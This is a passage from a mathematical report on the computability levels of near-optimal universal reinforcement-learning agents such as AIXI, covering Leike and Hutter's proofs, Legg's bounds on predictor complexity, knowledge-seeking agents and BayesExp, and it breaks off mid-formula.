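The theorem is still true, and the informal description that opens Leike and Hutter's proof leads to a correct argument. They suggest approximating each action's value to within ε/2 and choosing the action with the highest approximation. A machine with a halting oracle can do this. At each stage, it uses the oracle to check whether any later guess differs from the current one by more than a given margin, and it stops at the first stage where none does. Anything such a machine decides is Δ2. The machine never compares a value with a grid point, so the argument works wherever the value lies.

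### Switching only for a clear improvement

An ordinary program can also find a nearly best action directly. It needs estimates that converge to the value of each action after $h$, and a fixed margin δ > 0.

1. Start with any action as the current choice.
2. Improve the estimates for all actions by one stage.
3. If the highest estimate exceeds the estimate for the current choice by more than δ, switch to the action with the highest estimate. Otherwise keep the current choice.
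4. Go back to step 2.

In the earlier example of a tie, the estimate for α stayed at 0.5, while the estimate for β began at 0.6 and kept crossing 0.5. With δ = 0.05 and α as the first choice, the new procedure switches to β at the first stage and then keeps it, because 0.5 never exceeds a later estimate for β by more than 0.05.

The program's choice always settles. Eventually, every estimate stays within δ/4 of its true value. If the program switches to an action $b$ from then on, $b$ has the highest estimate, so its true value is at most δ/2 below the best. A later switch from $b$ to $c$ would require the estimate for $c$ to exceed the estimate for $b$ by more than δ. The true value of $c$ would then exceed that of $b$ by more than δ/2, which is impossible. So the program switches at most once more. After the last switch, no estimate exceeds the estimate for the current choice by more than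 δ, so the final action is at most δ worse than the best.

When two actions have nearly equal values, the program's choice between them may depend on the order in which it finds its estimates. The program still defines a single policy, because both it and its estimates are fixed.

### How small losses add up

An action is nearly best if its value is close to the highest possible, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. If the agent gives up a similarly small amount of value at every step, it may lose almost all the value it could have obtained.

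Let the discount weights be $0.99^t$. At each step, the agent can take α or β. Action β gives a reward of 0.94 at that step and every later one, whatever the agent does afterwards. Action α gives 0 and lets the agent choose again at the next step. Taking β is worth 0.94, and taking α is worth 0.99 × 0.94 = 0.9306, because the agent can still take β one step later. Waiting one step loses only 0.0094. With ε = 0.1, both values round down to 0.90. If α comes first in the order of preference, the rounded policy takes α at every step and never receives any reward. It loses 0.94, although according to the proof the loss should be below 0.1. The switching procedure with δ = 0.05 fails in the same way if it starts with α.

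The proof in the 2015 paper reappears unchanged in the journal paper and in Leike's thesis. It bounds the loss from one action but doesn't add up the losses over time.

Let $h_k$ be the history before step $k$, and let

$$d_k = V^*(h_k) - V^*(h_k\,\pi(h_k))$$

be the value that π gives up by its action at that step. The total loss is

$$V^*(h_t) - V^\pi(h_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\, d_k\right],$$

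where the expectation follows π in ν, and steps that the environment doesn't reach contribute 0. This comes from the recursive equation for V. The loss at step $t$ is $d_t$ plus $\Gamma_{t+1}/\Gamma_t$ times the expected loss at the next step. Substituting the same equation for the next step, and then for the one after it, produces the sum. The part left over after step $m$ is at most $\Gamma_{m+1}/\Gamma_t$, which tends to 0.

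For the weights $0.99^t$, the ratio $\Gamma_k/\Gamma_t$ is $0.99^{k-t}$. A loss of 0.01 at every step can therefore add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the whole range of possible values. The loss in the example reaches this total if β gives a reward of 1 instead of 0.94.

A tolerance that shrinks from step to step repairs the proof. Run the switching procedure with margin $\delta_k = \varepsilon \cdot 2^{-k}$ when choosing the action at step $k$. The program can read $k$ off the length of the history, so the policy remains limit computable. Its total loss from step $t$ on is

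$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \frac{\Gamma_k}{\Gamma_t}\, d_k\right] \;<\; \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \varepsilon \cdot 2^{-k} \;=\; \varepsilon \cdot 2^{1-t} \;\leq\; \varepsilon.$$

The first inequality is strict because $\Gamma_k$ tends to 0. In the example with ε = 0.1, the margins are 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and 0.00625. The fourth is smaller than the loss from waiting, so the agent takes β at step 4 at the latest and loses at most 0.94 × (1 − 0.99³) ≈ 0.028.

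With geometric weights $\gamma^t$, a constant margin slightly below ε(1 − γ) would also work. But for some discount functions no constant margin is small enough. If $\gamma_k = 1/k^2$, waiting at step $k$ loses about $1/k$ of the value that β offers. Every constant margin eventually exceeds this loss, and from then on the agent may wait forever. Halving the margin at each step works for every discount function. The bound doesn't use the discount weights, so the same margins also work for the agents with continuous utility functions that Wyeth and Hutter study, provided a program can converge to the value of each action.

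### A machine on which near-optimal AIXI solves the halting problem

A near-optimal AIXI can be limit computable but not computable. Leike and Hutter prove this by building a universal mixture in which the agent must decide whether a program halts, and the right answer has a much higher value than the wrong one.

Their environment ν behaves exactly like ξ until the first observation of 0. Suppose that this 0 comes at step $n+1$, after $n$ ones. The agent's action at step $n+2$ then decides everything that follows:

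- After α, every reward is 1/2.
- After β, the environment runs program $n$. If the program halts, every reward is 1. If it never halts, no further percept arrives.

(In the printed definition, the action at the step of the first 0 decides, so the agent would have to act before seeing that 0. The proof for exact AINU uses the next action, as here.)

The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac18\,\xi.$$

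The weights may add up to less than 1. A machine can generate ξ′ by following ν if its random input begins with 1, running the old machine U if the input begins with 000, and printing nothing otherwise. Since ξ′ contains ξ with positive weight, it gives positive weight to every lower semicomputable environment, as a universal mixture must.

Let $h$ be a history that ends with the first observation of 0, at step $n+1$. Because ν has copied ξ so far, ν(h) = ξ(h), and so ξ′(h) = ⅝ ξ(h). The posterior weight of ν is therefore ½ divided by ⅝, which is 4/5, and that of ξ is 1/5. Nothing is known about the values of α and β in ξ except that they lie between 0 and 1. This gives the following bounds:

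| Program $n$ | Value of α | Value of β |
|---|---|---|
| halts | at most 4/5 × 1/2 + 1/5 = 3/5 | at least 4/5 |
| never halts | at least 4/5 × 1/2 = 2/5 | at most 1/5 |

The better action's value is higher by at least 1/5 in both cases. Leike and Hutter use the prior weights 1/2 and 1/8 instead of the posterior ones, obtain a difference of at least 1/8, and set ε = 1/9. Their conclusion is correct, because a policy that takes the worse action after $h$ loses at least 1/5, which is more than 1/9. Every policy within 1/9 of optimal therefore takes β after $h$ exactly when program $n$ halts.

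We could decide whether program $n$ halts by writing down such a history and looking up the policy's action. Every 1/9-optimal policy for ξ′ is therefore Σ1-hard, however it handles close decisions.

Sufficiently extreme weights give a machine of this kind for every ε below 1/2, not only for 1/9. For example, with weights of 0.99 on ν and 0.01 on ξ, the better action leads by at least 0.99 × 1/2 − 0.01 = 0.485. The construction also works with a finite lifetime of $n+2$ steps, which leaves exactly one reward after the decision.

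### No universal machine makes near-optimal AIXI computable

Leike and Hutter prove that near-optimal policies are uncomputable, but their proof covers only a specially built machine. For V, the weaker statement that these policies aren't computable holds on every universal machine and for every ε below 1. The argument for this isn't in their papers, and it uses a stronger adversary than the one in their proof that exact AIXI is uncomputable.

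Let π be any computable policy. At each step, the environment μ gives a reward of 1 if the agent's action differs from π's and 0 otherwise. The observations never change. Since μ is computable, it has some weight $w_\mu > 0$ in ξ, and $\xi(h)$ is at least $w_\mu$ for every history $h$ that can occur in μ, whatever the agent's actions.

We now build a history in stages, starting from the empty one. At each stage, if there is a finite sequence of further actions for which ξ gives the percepts of μ a probability of at most 0.99, we add these actions and percepts to the history. Each addition multiplies $\xi(h)$ by at most 0.99, and $\xi(h)$ never falls below $w_\mu$, so there can be only finitely many additions. If $w_\mu$ is $2^{-500}$, there are at most 34,483. After the last addition, ξ predicts the response of μ with probability above 0.99 for every sequence of further actions, however long.

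After this history, following π has a value of at most 0.01 under ξ, because ξ assigns a probability close to 1 to π receiving no reward. Always doing the opposite of π has a value of at least 0.99, so the value of π is at least 0.98 below the optimal value. Replacing 0.99 with a number close enough to 1 makes this loss as close to 1 as we like.

The policy π might never produce this history, because the history may contain actions π wouldn't take. But ε-optimality requires π to act well after every history. The published construction with ξ′ doesn't rely on histories that π would never produce, because the agent can reach the decisive choice whatever it did before.

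### Near-optimal policies for the iterative value

A tolerance removes the difficulty of ties but not the extra difficulty of the iterative value W. Leike and Hutter show this by changing what happens after β. The environment now runs the "conditional heaven" described earlier, a series of searches that all succeed exactly when $n$ is in a given Π2 set A, and gives a reward of 1 after each success.

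In this environment, β has a W of 1 if $n$ is in A and 0 otherwise, while α has a W of 1/2. The same mixture with weights 1/2 and 1/8 again gives the better action a lead of at least 1/5. Every policy within 1/9 of optimal under W can therefore be used to decide whether any given $n$ is in A. Such a policy is Π2-hard, so no program's guesses can converge to it.

A machine with a halting oracle can converge to W. If this machine runs the switching procedure, it settles on a nearly best action after each history, which gives an upper bound of Δ3 for the resulting policy. With a finite lifetime, an ordinary program can converge to W, so the upper bound is Δ2.

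These upper bounds apply to an agent that takes a nearly best action at each step. They don't guarantee a policy whose total W is nearly optimal after every history, because such a policy may not exist. In the earlier example where the plan with the highest W changed after the first step, the agent could play safe or gamble at the second step. Planning to gamble falls 0.125 short of the highest W when evaluated before the first step, and playing safe falls 0.25 short when evaluated after it, so for ε = 0.1 no policy in that environment is ε-optimal under W after every history.

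### A known environment that never ends

If the environment μ is computable and never ends, an ε-optimal policy is computable, so the tolerance lowers AIMU's level from Δ2 to Δ1. Leike and Hutter prove this with the truncated look-ahead described earlier, which here uses only computable probabilities. With the weights $0.99^t$, looking 459 steps ahead leaves out less than 0.01 of the value.

As before, the single-step tolerances have to shrink. At step $k$, the program computes the value of each action to within half of $\varepsilon \cdot 2^{-k}$ and takes the action with the highest result. The losses add up to less than $\varepsilon$, and every calculation ends. With the weights $0.99^t$, the program has to look about 69 steps further ahead each time the tolerance halves.

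In the environment that had no computable optimal policy, the agent had to guess whether program $n$ would output 0 or 1, and the environment ran the program one computation step per time step. If the program halts 10,000 steps later, the right guess is worth $0.99^{10{,}000}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-44}$. A near-optimal agent can therefore run the program itself for a limited number of steps and guess anything if it hasn't halted by then.

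Discounting doesn't help in the same way in ν, the environment that copies ξ. There, program $n$ runs entirely between two percepts, so the reward arrives at the same time step whether the program halts after ten computation steps or 10,000. An environment that may get stuck can make the next reward depend on an unlimited amount of computation.

### Letting ε shrink to 0

With a fixed ε, an agent can ignore any possible gain smaller than ε. Suppose the agent has taken α at every step and received no reward. Under ξ, the value of continuing this way tends to 0. Suppose also that β has a value of 0.001, because some environments in ξ give a reward of 1 forever after β, and that no other plan is worth more. A policy that takes α forever is within 0.01 of the best value, so it can be 0.01-optimal at all these histories. Exact AIXI would eventually try β, once the value of continuing with α fell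 below 0.001.

Leike and Hutter point out that ε can shrink over time, at any computable rate, without changing the level of the policy. If ε(t) is positive, never increases and tends to 0, the switching procedure with margin $\varepsilon(k) \cdot 2^{-k}$ at step $k$ gives a limit computable policy π with

$$V^*_\xi(h_t) - V^\pi_\xi(h_t) < \varepsilon(t) \to 0.$$

Such a policy can't ignore β forever, because it has to change its plan once ε(t) and the value of continuing with α are both below 0.0005. Even the policy built for a constant ε improves over time. With ε = 0.1, its loss from step 11 on is below $0.1 \times 2^{-10}$, or about 0.0001.

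In the 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter conclude that settling for ε-optimal policies "is not very restrictive". This is right for value under ξ, since the loss can fall as fast as any computable function. But the tolerance at any particular history must remain positive. In the environment that makes exact AINU Π2-hard, the agent chooses at step $n+2$, with a margin of $\varepsilon \cdot 2^{-n-2}$. A failure of search $i$ alone makes α worse by only $2^{-i-1}$. Since $i$ can be arbitrarily large, this difference can be below the margin, in which case the agent doesn't have to detect the failure.

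### The levels of ε-optimal policies

The table gives the levels for a fixed ε. The lower bounds for AINU and for specially built machines hold for a suitable ε, such as 1/9. For W, the upper bounds for AINU and AIXI apply to choosing a nearly best action at each step.

| Agent | Value | Upper bound | Lower bound | Lower bound proved for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | V or W | Δ1 | – | – |
| AINU | V | Δ2 | Σ1-hard | one constructed environment |
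| AIXI | V | Δ2 | not computable | every universal machine |
| AIXI | V | Δ2 | Σ1-hard | a specially built machine |
| AINU | W | Δ3 | Π2-hard | one constructed environment |
| AIXI | W | Δ3 | Π2-hard | a specially built machine |
| AINU | W, finite lifetime | Δ2 | Σ1-hard | one constructed environment |
| AIXI | W, finite lifetime | Δ2 | Σ1-hard | a specially built machine |

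## What is lost by stopping the approximation after a finite time?

Because a near-optimal version of AIXI is limit computable, an ordinary program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the agent's actions. Leike and Hutter consider limit computability the minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because they think a model above that level would be useless as a guide to practical research. For any single history, some finite number of stages is enough, and one could write that number into the program. But no program can find a sufficient number for every history.

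### No program computes a sufficient waiting time

An old example in *Kolmogorov complexity as a language* (2011) shows the problem. Suppose we number all programs from 1, run them in parallel, and add $2^{-n}$ to a running total whenever program $n$ halts. The total rises towards a limit of at most 1. If some program could compute, for every $n$, a stage after which the total grows by less than $2^{-n}$, we could decide the halting problem. If program $n$ had not halted by that stage, it never would, because its halting would add $2^{-n}$. The halting problem is undecidable, so no such program exists.

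The switching procedure for AIXI has no computable waiting time either. If a program could compute, for every history, a stage by which the procedure has settled on its final action, we would have a computable ε-optimal policy. The previous section ruled out such a policy for the recursive value V on every universal machine and for every ε below 1. For the same reason, no program can bound the error of the value estimates at each stage, since we could then wait until the errors were small enough and choose an action.

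Restricting the mixture to environments that never end wouldn't help. The forum post *an anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, which has not been peer reviewed, claims an anytime algorithm for a weighted mixture of all computable probability measures. Hutter and Muchnik had conjectured that this was impossible. Even if the proof is right, the algorithm has no computable waiting time, because such a mixture learns every computable sequence and so, by Putnam's argument, isn't computable.

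A program can sometimes determine that it has run long enough. In the earlier example with three finished inputs, M(1 | 0) had to lie between 5/8 and 3/4, which is narrow enough for some purposes. This method usually fails after a long string x. The unfinished inputs always include those on which the universal machine runs forever without printing anything, and their total weight is a fixed positive number, say $2^{-20}$. If x contains 60 random bits, M(x) may be around $2^{-60}$. Running the inputs then cannot rule out that the unfinished ones contribute almost all of M(x), so it leaves almost any probability possible for the next bit.

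### Waiting times and the busy beaver function

Let $T(m)$ be the longest running time of any halting program of at most $m$ bits. $T$ is a version of the busy beaver function, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, and it eventually exceeds every computable function $f$. This is because a program can contain the number $m$, compute $f(m)$ and then count up to it. Such a program needs only about $2\log_2 m$ bits plus a constant, which is less than $m$ for large $m$, yet it runs for more than $f(m)$ steps.

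Bienvenu and Shen (2011), in *Random semicomputable reals revisited*, connect this function with the speed of approximation from below. Take a computable series of non-negative fractions with a finite sum, and let N(m) be the number of terms after which less than $2^{-m}$ is missing. They prove that

$$N(m) \geq T(m - c) \quad \text{for some constant } c \text{ and all } m$$

exactly when the sum is a random number. Random here means that every program that prints the first $n$ binary digits has at least $n$ bits, up to a constant. The condition mentions only the sum, so no rearrangement of the series and no cleverer way of approaching the same number from below can avoid the delay.

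M(0), the probability that the universal machine's output begins with 0, is a random number in this sense. Consider a machine that reads a program from its random input, runs it, and prints 0 if it halts. It prints 0 with probability Ω, the halting probability that Gregory Chaitin defined and proved random. Since U imitates this machine after some prefix $s$,

$$M(0) = 2^{-|s|}\,\Omega + r,$$

where $r$ is the probability that the input doesn't begin with $s$ and the output begins with 0. Multiplying a random number by a fraction leaves it random. As Bienvenu and Shen show, so does adding a lower semicomputable number to a random number of the same kind, and $r$ is lower semicomputable. To know M(0) to within $2^{-m}$, a program therefore has to run for at least as many stages as the longest-running halting program of $m - c$ bits.

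The wait is not much longer than that. A program that contains the first $m$ binary digits of M(0) can run the approximation until it passes the number given by those digits, and then halt. The program is about $m + 2\log_2 m$ bits long, plus a constant, and when it halts, the approximation is within $2^{-m}$ of M(0). So the wait for this accuracy is at most T evaluated at the program's length.

An agent's choices can take as long to settle. On the specially built machine of the previous section, a 1/9-optimal policy takes action β after $n$ ones and a zero exactly when program $n$ halts. Suppose a procedure converging to such a policy has settled by stage B for every $n$ up to 1,000. We could then tell from its actions at stage B which of these programs halt, and run those to find the longest running time among them. If we could compute such a B from any upper limit on $n$, we could also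 compute the busy beaver function.

### An agent has to act before the limit

A program that only predicts can keep revising its probability estimates forever. An agent has to act before the next percept arrives and may not be able to undo the action, so it needs a rule for when to stop computing. It might stop after a million stages, or once its estimates have changed by less than 0.001 over the last million stages. It might also compute for longer as it ages, using $2^t$ stages at step $t$. AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI discussed later, uses fixed limits on computation time and program length.

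If the stopping rule is computable and always stops the approximation, the agent follows a computable policy π and receives no reward in the adversarial environment μ from the proof that AIXI is uncomputable. A rule that stops only when the best action is certain doesn't avoid this, because after some histories the approximation never reaches certainty and the agent never acts.

Stopping at a random time helps only partly. If the agent has two actions, an environment can estimate the probability that the agent takes each one to within 0.05 and reward the action with the lower estimate. The agent then takes the rewarded action with probability at most 0.55 at each step, while a policy that always takes it receives every reward.

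If the agent computes for longer, its old adversary no longer defeats it, but the new stopping rule defines a new policy, which a new adversary can defeat. The new adversary must also run the longer computation to work out which action to punish.

### How long a near-optimal program must be

The adversary also gives a lower bound on the length of any program that does almost as well as AIXI. The bound and its proof are this report's own.

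No computable policy is ε-optimal after every history, but the histories that show this may contain actions the policy would never take. So we ask for less, namely that the loss $V^*_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\xi(h)$ stays below ε after every history $h$ that π itself can produce. Let $w_\mu$ be the weight of the adversarial environment μ in ξ, and let $h_t$ be the history before step $t$ when π acts in μ. Two facts from the earlier proof are enough here:

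- deviating from π after $h_t$ is worth at least $w_\mu$ under ξ, however large $t$ is;
- the value of following π after $h_t$ tends to 0.

Hence

$$\varepsilon \;>\; V^*_\xi(h_t) - V^\pi_\xi(h_t) \;\geq\; w_\mu - V^\pi_\xi(h_t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

and since the last term tends to 0, $w_\mu$ is at most ε.

Now suppose that ξ uses the usual weights, proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, and let K(π) be the length of the shortest program that computes π. Adding a fixed set of instructions to that program gives a description of μ, so K(μ) is at most K(π) plus a constant. Therefore $2^{-K(\pi) - c} \leq w_\mu \leq \varepsilon$, where $c$ depends only on the universal machine, and

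$$K(\pi) \;\geq\; \log_2 \frac{1}{\varepsilon} - c.$$

Each halving of the permitted loss raises the minimum program length by one bit.

For a fixed policy π, the weight $w_\mu$ is a fixed positive number, and the loss after $h_t$ eventually stays above, say, half of it. So no computable policy has a loss that shrinks to 0 along all its own histories, on any universal machine. This remains true if the agent computes for $2^t$ stages at step $t$, or for any other computable number, because one program still describes everything it does. The limit computable policies of the previous section do have a loss that shrinks to 0, as fast as any computable function. (Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, bases a philosophical objection on a related fact, that computable approximations to Solomonoff's predictions do not always converge.)

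The bound is weak in practice. For a loss below one millionth, it only requires the program to be at least about 20 bits long, less the constant, and ordinary software is millions of bits long. Even a long program may fail to reach a small loss. On the machine where near-optimal AIXI solves the halting problem, the decisive histories include some that π itself produces, so no computable policy of any length keeps its loss below 1/9 there.

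The constant $c$ can also be so large that the bound is vacuous. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, start from any computable policy π and build a universal machine with a "dogmatic prior". With ε = 0.01, this prior gives weight 1/2 to an environment that copies ξ as long as the agent follows π and gives reward 0 forever after any deviation. It gives weight 0.005 to ξ itself. After any history that π produces, the first environment has a posterior weight of 0.5/0.505, or about 0.99. No other policy does better than π in that environment, so deviating can help only in ξ, which has the remaining weight of less than 0.01. Even the policy that always takes α therefore loses less than 0.01 along its own histories on a machine built for it.

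If we judge policies only by their value before the first step, computable ones can come as close to AIXI as we like. Leike and Hutter show this with a lookup table that stores AIXI's actions for the first $k$ steps, where $k$ is large enough that later rewards barely affect the value. With the weights $0.99^t$ and a permitted loss of 0.01, $k$ is again 459, and with four possible percepts the table has about $10^{276}$ entries. A program containing this table exists, but the proof gives no way to find the entries.

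| Where the loss must stay below ε | Computable policies |
|---|---|
| before the first step | exist for every ε > 0 on every universal machine |
| after every history the policy can produce | need at least $\log_2(1/\varepsilon) - c$ bits; on some machines none exists for ε = 1/9 |
| after every history | none exists for any ε < 1 on any universal machine |

### Powerful predictors have to be complex

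In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) had used a similar adversary to study which sequences a computable program can learn. He considers programs that read the beginning of a binary sequence and guess the next bit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on. It may use unlimited time, memory and data, as long as each guess takes a finite time. The complexity K of a sequence or a predictor is the length of the shortest program that computes it.

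A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. Always guessing 0 is enough for any sequence that ends in zeros forever, even if it begins with a billion random bits. But no simple predictor learns every sequence of moderate complexity. As in Putnam's argument, writing the opposite of each guess of a predictor $p$ gives a sequence that $p$ never predicts correctly, and its complexity is at most K(p) plus a constant. If $p$ learns every computable sequence of complexity at most $n$, this sequence must have a complexity above $n$. Legg concludes that

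$$K(p) > n - c$$

for every such predictor $p$, where $c$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $n$ or $p$.

He also shows that this bound is nearly exact. For every $n$, some predictor learns all computable sequences of complexity at most $n$ and satisfies

$$K(p) < n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1) + c.$$

For $n$ = 1,000, that is about 1,021 bits plus the constant. The predictor contains the number $h$ of programs of at most $n$ bits that print forever. After seeing $k$ bits, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It then picks one whose output agrees with the observed bits and guesses that program's next bit. Once $k$ is large enough, the only programs that print $k+1$ bits are the $h$ that never stop printing, and only those that print the true sequence still agree with the observations.

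The predictor uses the number $h$ as a stopping rule. If $h$ is one too large, the predictor eventually gets stuck waiting for a program that will never print enough. With a value one too small, it may stop before the program it needs has printed its next bit. No program can compute $h$ for every $n$, because that would give a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence, which is impossible. But for each $n$, $h$ is finite and can be written in about $n$ bits.

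Legg proves that for every $n$ there is a single computable sequence that no predictor shorter than $n$ bits can learn, although the sequence's complexity is only $n$ plus a term that grows like $\log_2 n$. To construct it, he combines all predictors shorter than $n$ bits into one, which always follows the predictor with the fewest errors so far, and makes each bit of the sequence the opposite of the combined predictor's guess. At every step, the predictor with the fewest errors therefore makes another error. Because there are finitely many predictors, each one's error count grows without limit.

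These sequences take an enormous time to compute. Legg shows that one short, fixed predictor learns every sequence for which some program prints the $n$-th bit within $2^n$ steps, for all sufficiently large $n$. At the hundredth bit, this limit is about $10^{30}$ steps. The proof also works with any faster-growing computable limit in place of $2^n$, so complex predictors are necessary only for sequences whose computation exceeds such limits infinitely often. The short predictor is impractical because before each guess it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each.

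### Predictors whose power no proof can establish

Legg's last theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about such predictors. For any consistent formal system that can express the statement "$p$ learns every computable sequence of complexity at most $n$", there is a number $m$ such that the system proves no true statement of this form with $n > m$, for any predictor $p$. For reasonable choices of the formal system and the universal machine, Legg puts $m$ "in the order of 1000" bits, which is 125 bytes, or about a line or two of text.

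The proof resembles Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses a program that searches through all proofs in the system for a proof of such a statement with a given $n$, and outputs the predictor $p$ it finds. The program needs on the order of $\log_2 n$ bits to encode $n$, plus a fixed amount of code. If the search succeeded, $K(p)$ would be at most about that size. But a predictor that learns all these sequences has a complexity above $n - c$, which contradicts this bound for large $n$.

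This argument assumes that everything the system proves about predictors is true, which is a stronger condition than consistency. Consistency is enough if the system can also prove the bound $K(p) > n - c$. The system could then prove both that $p$ has no short program and, from a record of the search, that $p$ has one.

The theorem leaves more room for analysis than Legg suggests. He concludes that beyond some level of complexity, mathematics can't find these algorithms, and that the development of very general predictors must become mainly experimental. But his construction comes with a proof that the predictor works if it contains the right $h$. Since $h$ is below $2^{n+1}$, for $n$ = 1,000 we have a finite list of candidates, and one of them is certain to succeed, although the formal system can't prove which one.

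Legg extends both conclusions to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring rewards. He gives no separate proof, but the extension is easy to prove for environments in which each action is a guess at the next bit of a sequence and each correct guess earns a reward of 1. If a computable agent earns every reward from some point on in all such environments with sequences of complexity at most $n$, it contains a predictor that learns all these sequences, so its program must be at least about $n$ bits long.

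## Where do other universal agents fall in the hierarchy?

The agents so far all maximise reward, and those that learn use the mixture ξ. Other universal agents maximise how much they learn instead, add bursts of exploration to AIXI, or replace ξ's class of environments with one in which the best agent is no harder to compute than the environments. Most of these agents become limit computable if a small tolerance is allowed, and agents of the last kind can be both limit computable and exactly optimal.

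### Agents that seek knowledge instead of reward

Laurent Orseau proposed agents that ignore rewards and act only to learn about their environment. Leike and Hutter determine upper bounds for two of them. Both agents use $\xi_{\text{norm}}$, the mixture ξ after Solomonoff's normalisation. Let $h$ be a history of $t-1$ steps, $m$ the last step of the agent's lifetime, and $e$ the remaining percepts $e_t \ldots e_m$.

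The entropy-seeking agent maximises

$$V_H^\pi(h) = \sum_{e} -\,\xi_{\text{norm}}(e \mid h)\,\log_2 \xi_{\text{norm}}(e \mid h),$$

where the actions follow π. This is the expected surprise of the future percepts, measured in bits. A percept to which the agent gave probability 1/8 counts for three bits.

The information-seeking agent maximises the expected change in its beliefs about which environment it is in:

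$$V_I^\pi(h) = \sum_{\nu} \frac{w_\nu\,\nu(h)}{\xi_{\text{norm}}(h)} \sum_{e} \nu(e \mid h)\,\log_2 \frac{\nu(e \mid h)}{\xi_{\text{norm}}(e \mid h)}.$$

The inner sum is large when ν's predictions differ from those of the mixture, because the percepts then help distinguish ν from the other environments.

The two goals come apart when there is noise. Suppose action α always shows the result of a fair coin flip, while action β shows 0 in one environment and 1 in another, and the agent gives these environments probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. For a single step, the values in bits are:

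| Action | Entropy | Information |
|---|---|---|
| α | 1 | 0 |
| β | 0.469 | 0.469 |

The entropy-seeking agent observes coin flips for its entire lifetime, although they provide no information about which environment it is in. The information-seeking agent takes action β and identifies its environment.

Normalisation matters because environments can end. In an example from Leike and Hutter, the agent considers two environments equally likely. After action α, one environment shows 0 with probability 0.1, the other shows 1 with probability 0.1, and each otherwise ends. After action β, both show 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise end. With the unnormalised mixture, α has an entropy of about 0.432 bits and β has 0.5, so the agent prefers β even though only α can distinguish the environments. After normalisation, α has an entropy of one bit and β has zero, so the agent prefers α.

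### Why a finite lifetime gives Δ3 and Δ2

With a finite lifetime $m$, which is again an input to the policy, only finitely many percept sequences can follow $h$. A program can converge to the probability that $\xi_{\text{norm}}$ gives to each sequence, and therefore to the entropy, which is a finite sum of continuous functions of these probabilities. Normalisation doesn't raise the level, because conditioning on the past already requires a division.

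Leike and Hutter also use their lemma about sums, products and logarithms for the information-seeking value $V_I$, but the lemma doesn't cover the sum over infinitely many environments in $V_I$. A machine with a halting oracle can approximate this sum. The total of all the weights $w_\nu$ is a limit of rising lower bounds, so the machine can find finitely many environments whose weights add up to within a tiny amount δ of the total. For a given $h$ and $m$, the remaining environments contribute at most δ times a constant that the machine can also compute. It can therefore calculate $V_I$ to any accuracy, which makes $V_I$ limit computable.

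The rest of the argument is the same as for AIXI with the value V, so exactly optimal policies are Δ3 because of ties, and some ε-optimal policies are Δ2. Leike and Hutter prove no lower bounds for these agents. They leave open whether the Δ3 bound for exactly optimal policies can be improved, but expect that it can't.

### What an infinite horizon changes

In his thesis, Leike warns that these levels may not hold for an infinite horizon with discounting. The proof that V is limit computable relied on a numerator that never decreases, but entropy can decrease. For example, if there are two possible percepts and the probability of one rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. Leike therefore gives only Δ3 for the discounted values, Δ4 for optimal policies and Δ3 for ε-optimal policies.

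We can lower each of these bounds by one level if the discount weight $\gamma_k$ multiplies only the knowledge gained at step $k$. The argument, which isn't in the thesis, uses a limit on what the distant future can add instead of monotonicity. With $n$ possible percepts, the expected entropy of each step is at most $\log_2 n$ bits, so everything after step $m$ adds at most $\log_2 n \cdot \Gamma_{m+1}/\Gamma_t$ to the value. With four percepts and the weights $0.99^t$, looking 459 steps ahead leaves out less than 0.02 bits. A machine with a halting oracle can calculate the value from steps up to $m$ to any accuracy, as it did for rewards of both signs, so the discounted entropy value is limit computable.

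When an environment in the mixture loses probability but $\xi_{\text{norm}}$ does not, the expected information gain of a step can be negative. It still lies between $-\log_2(n+1)$ and $\log_2 n$, so the same argument works.

This works only if knowledge still counts after the agent gains it. The formula for $V_I$ weights each percept sequence by the probability that it lasts until step $m$, so if an environment ends earlier, whatever the agent learned in it contributes nothing to the value. Letting $m$ grow then reintroduces the extra quantifier of the iterative value W. An infinite horizon therefore raises the level in the hierarchy when a later ending can cancel earlier gains, not only when entropy can fall.

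### BayesExp

AIXI may explore too little. On a machine with the dogmatic prior described earlier, it can follow a poor policy forever because it expects no reward after any deviation. In his 2013 doctoral thesis, Tor Lattimore defined BayesExp, an agent that adds information-seeking to AIXI. BayesExp uses the effective horizon $H_t(\varepsilon)$, the smallest number of steps $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k} \leq \varepsilon\,\Gamma_t$. It takes thresholds $\varepsilon_t$ that shrink to 0 and proceeds as follows at step $t$.

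1. It computes the highest information-seeking value for the next $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
2. If this value exceeds $\varepsilon_t$, the agent follows an optimal information-seeking policy for $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps.
3. Otherwise, it takes one step of an optimal reward-seeking policy for ξ.

BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for suitable discount functions. This means that in every computable stochastic environment, the gap between the best possible value and the agent's own value, averaged over all steps so far, tends to 0 with probability 1. The agent can still explore in bursts, as long as the fraction of time they take up tends to 0.

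The agent exploits only when it would learn little from any plan within the effective horizon. Every plan, including those the agent doesn't carry out, then has nearly the same results under the mixture ξ as in the true environment, so a plan that is good under ξ is also good in the true environment. AIXI lacks this guarantee because it learns from its history only about the policy it follows.

The thresholds must not shrink too fast. Suppose the agent can expect to gain at most C bits over its whole life. Then roughly $C/\varepsilon_t$ exploration phases fit into the first $t$ steps, each with at most about $H_t(\varepsilon_t)$ steps, so exploration takes up a share of about

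$$C \cdot \frac{H_t(\varepsilon_t)}{t\,\varepsilon_t}$$

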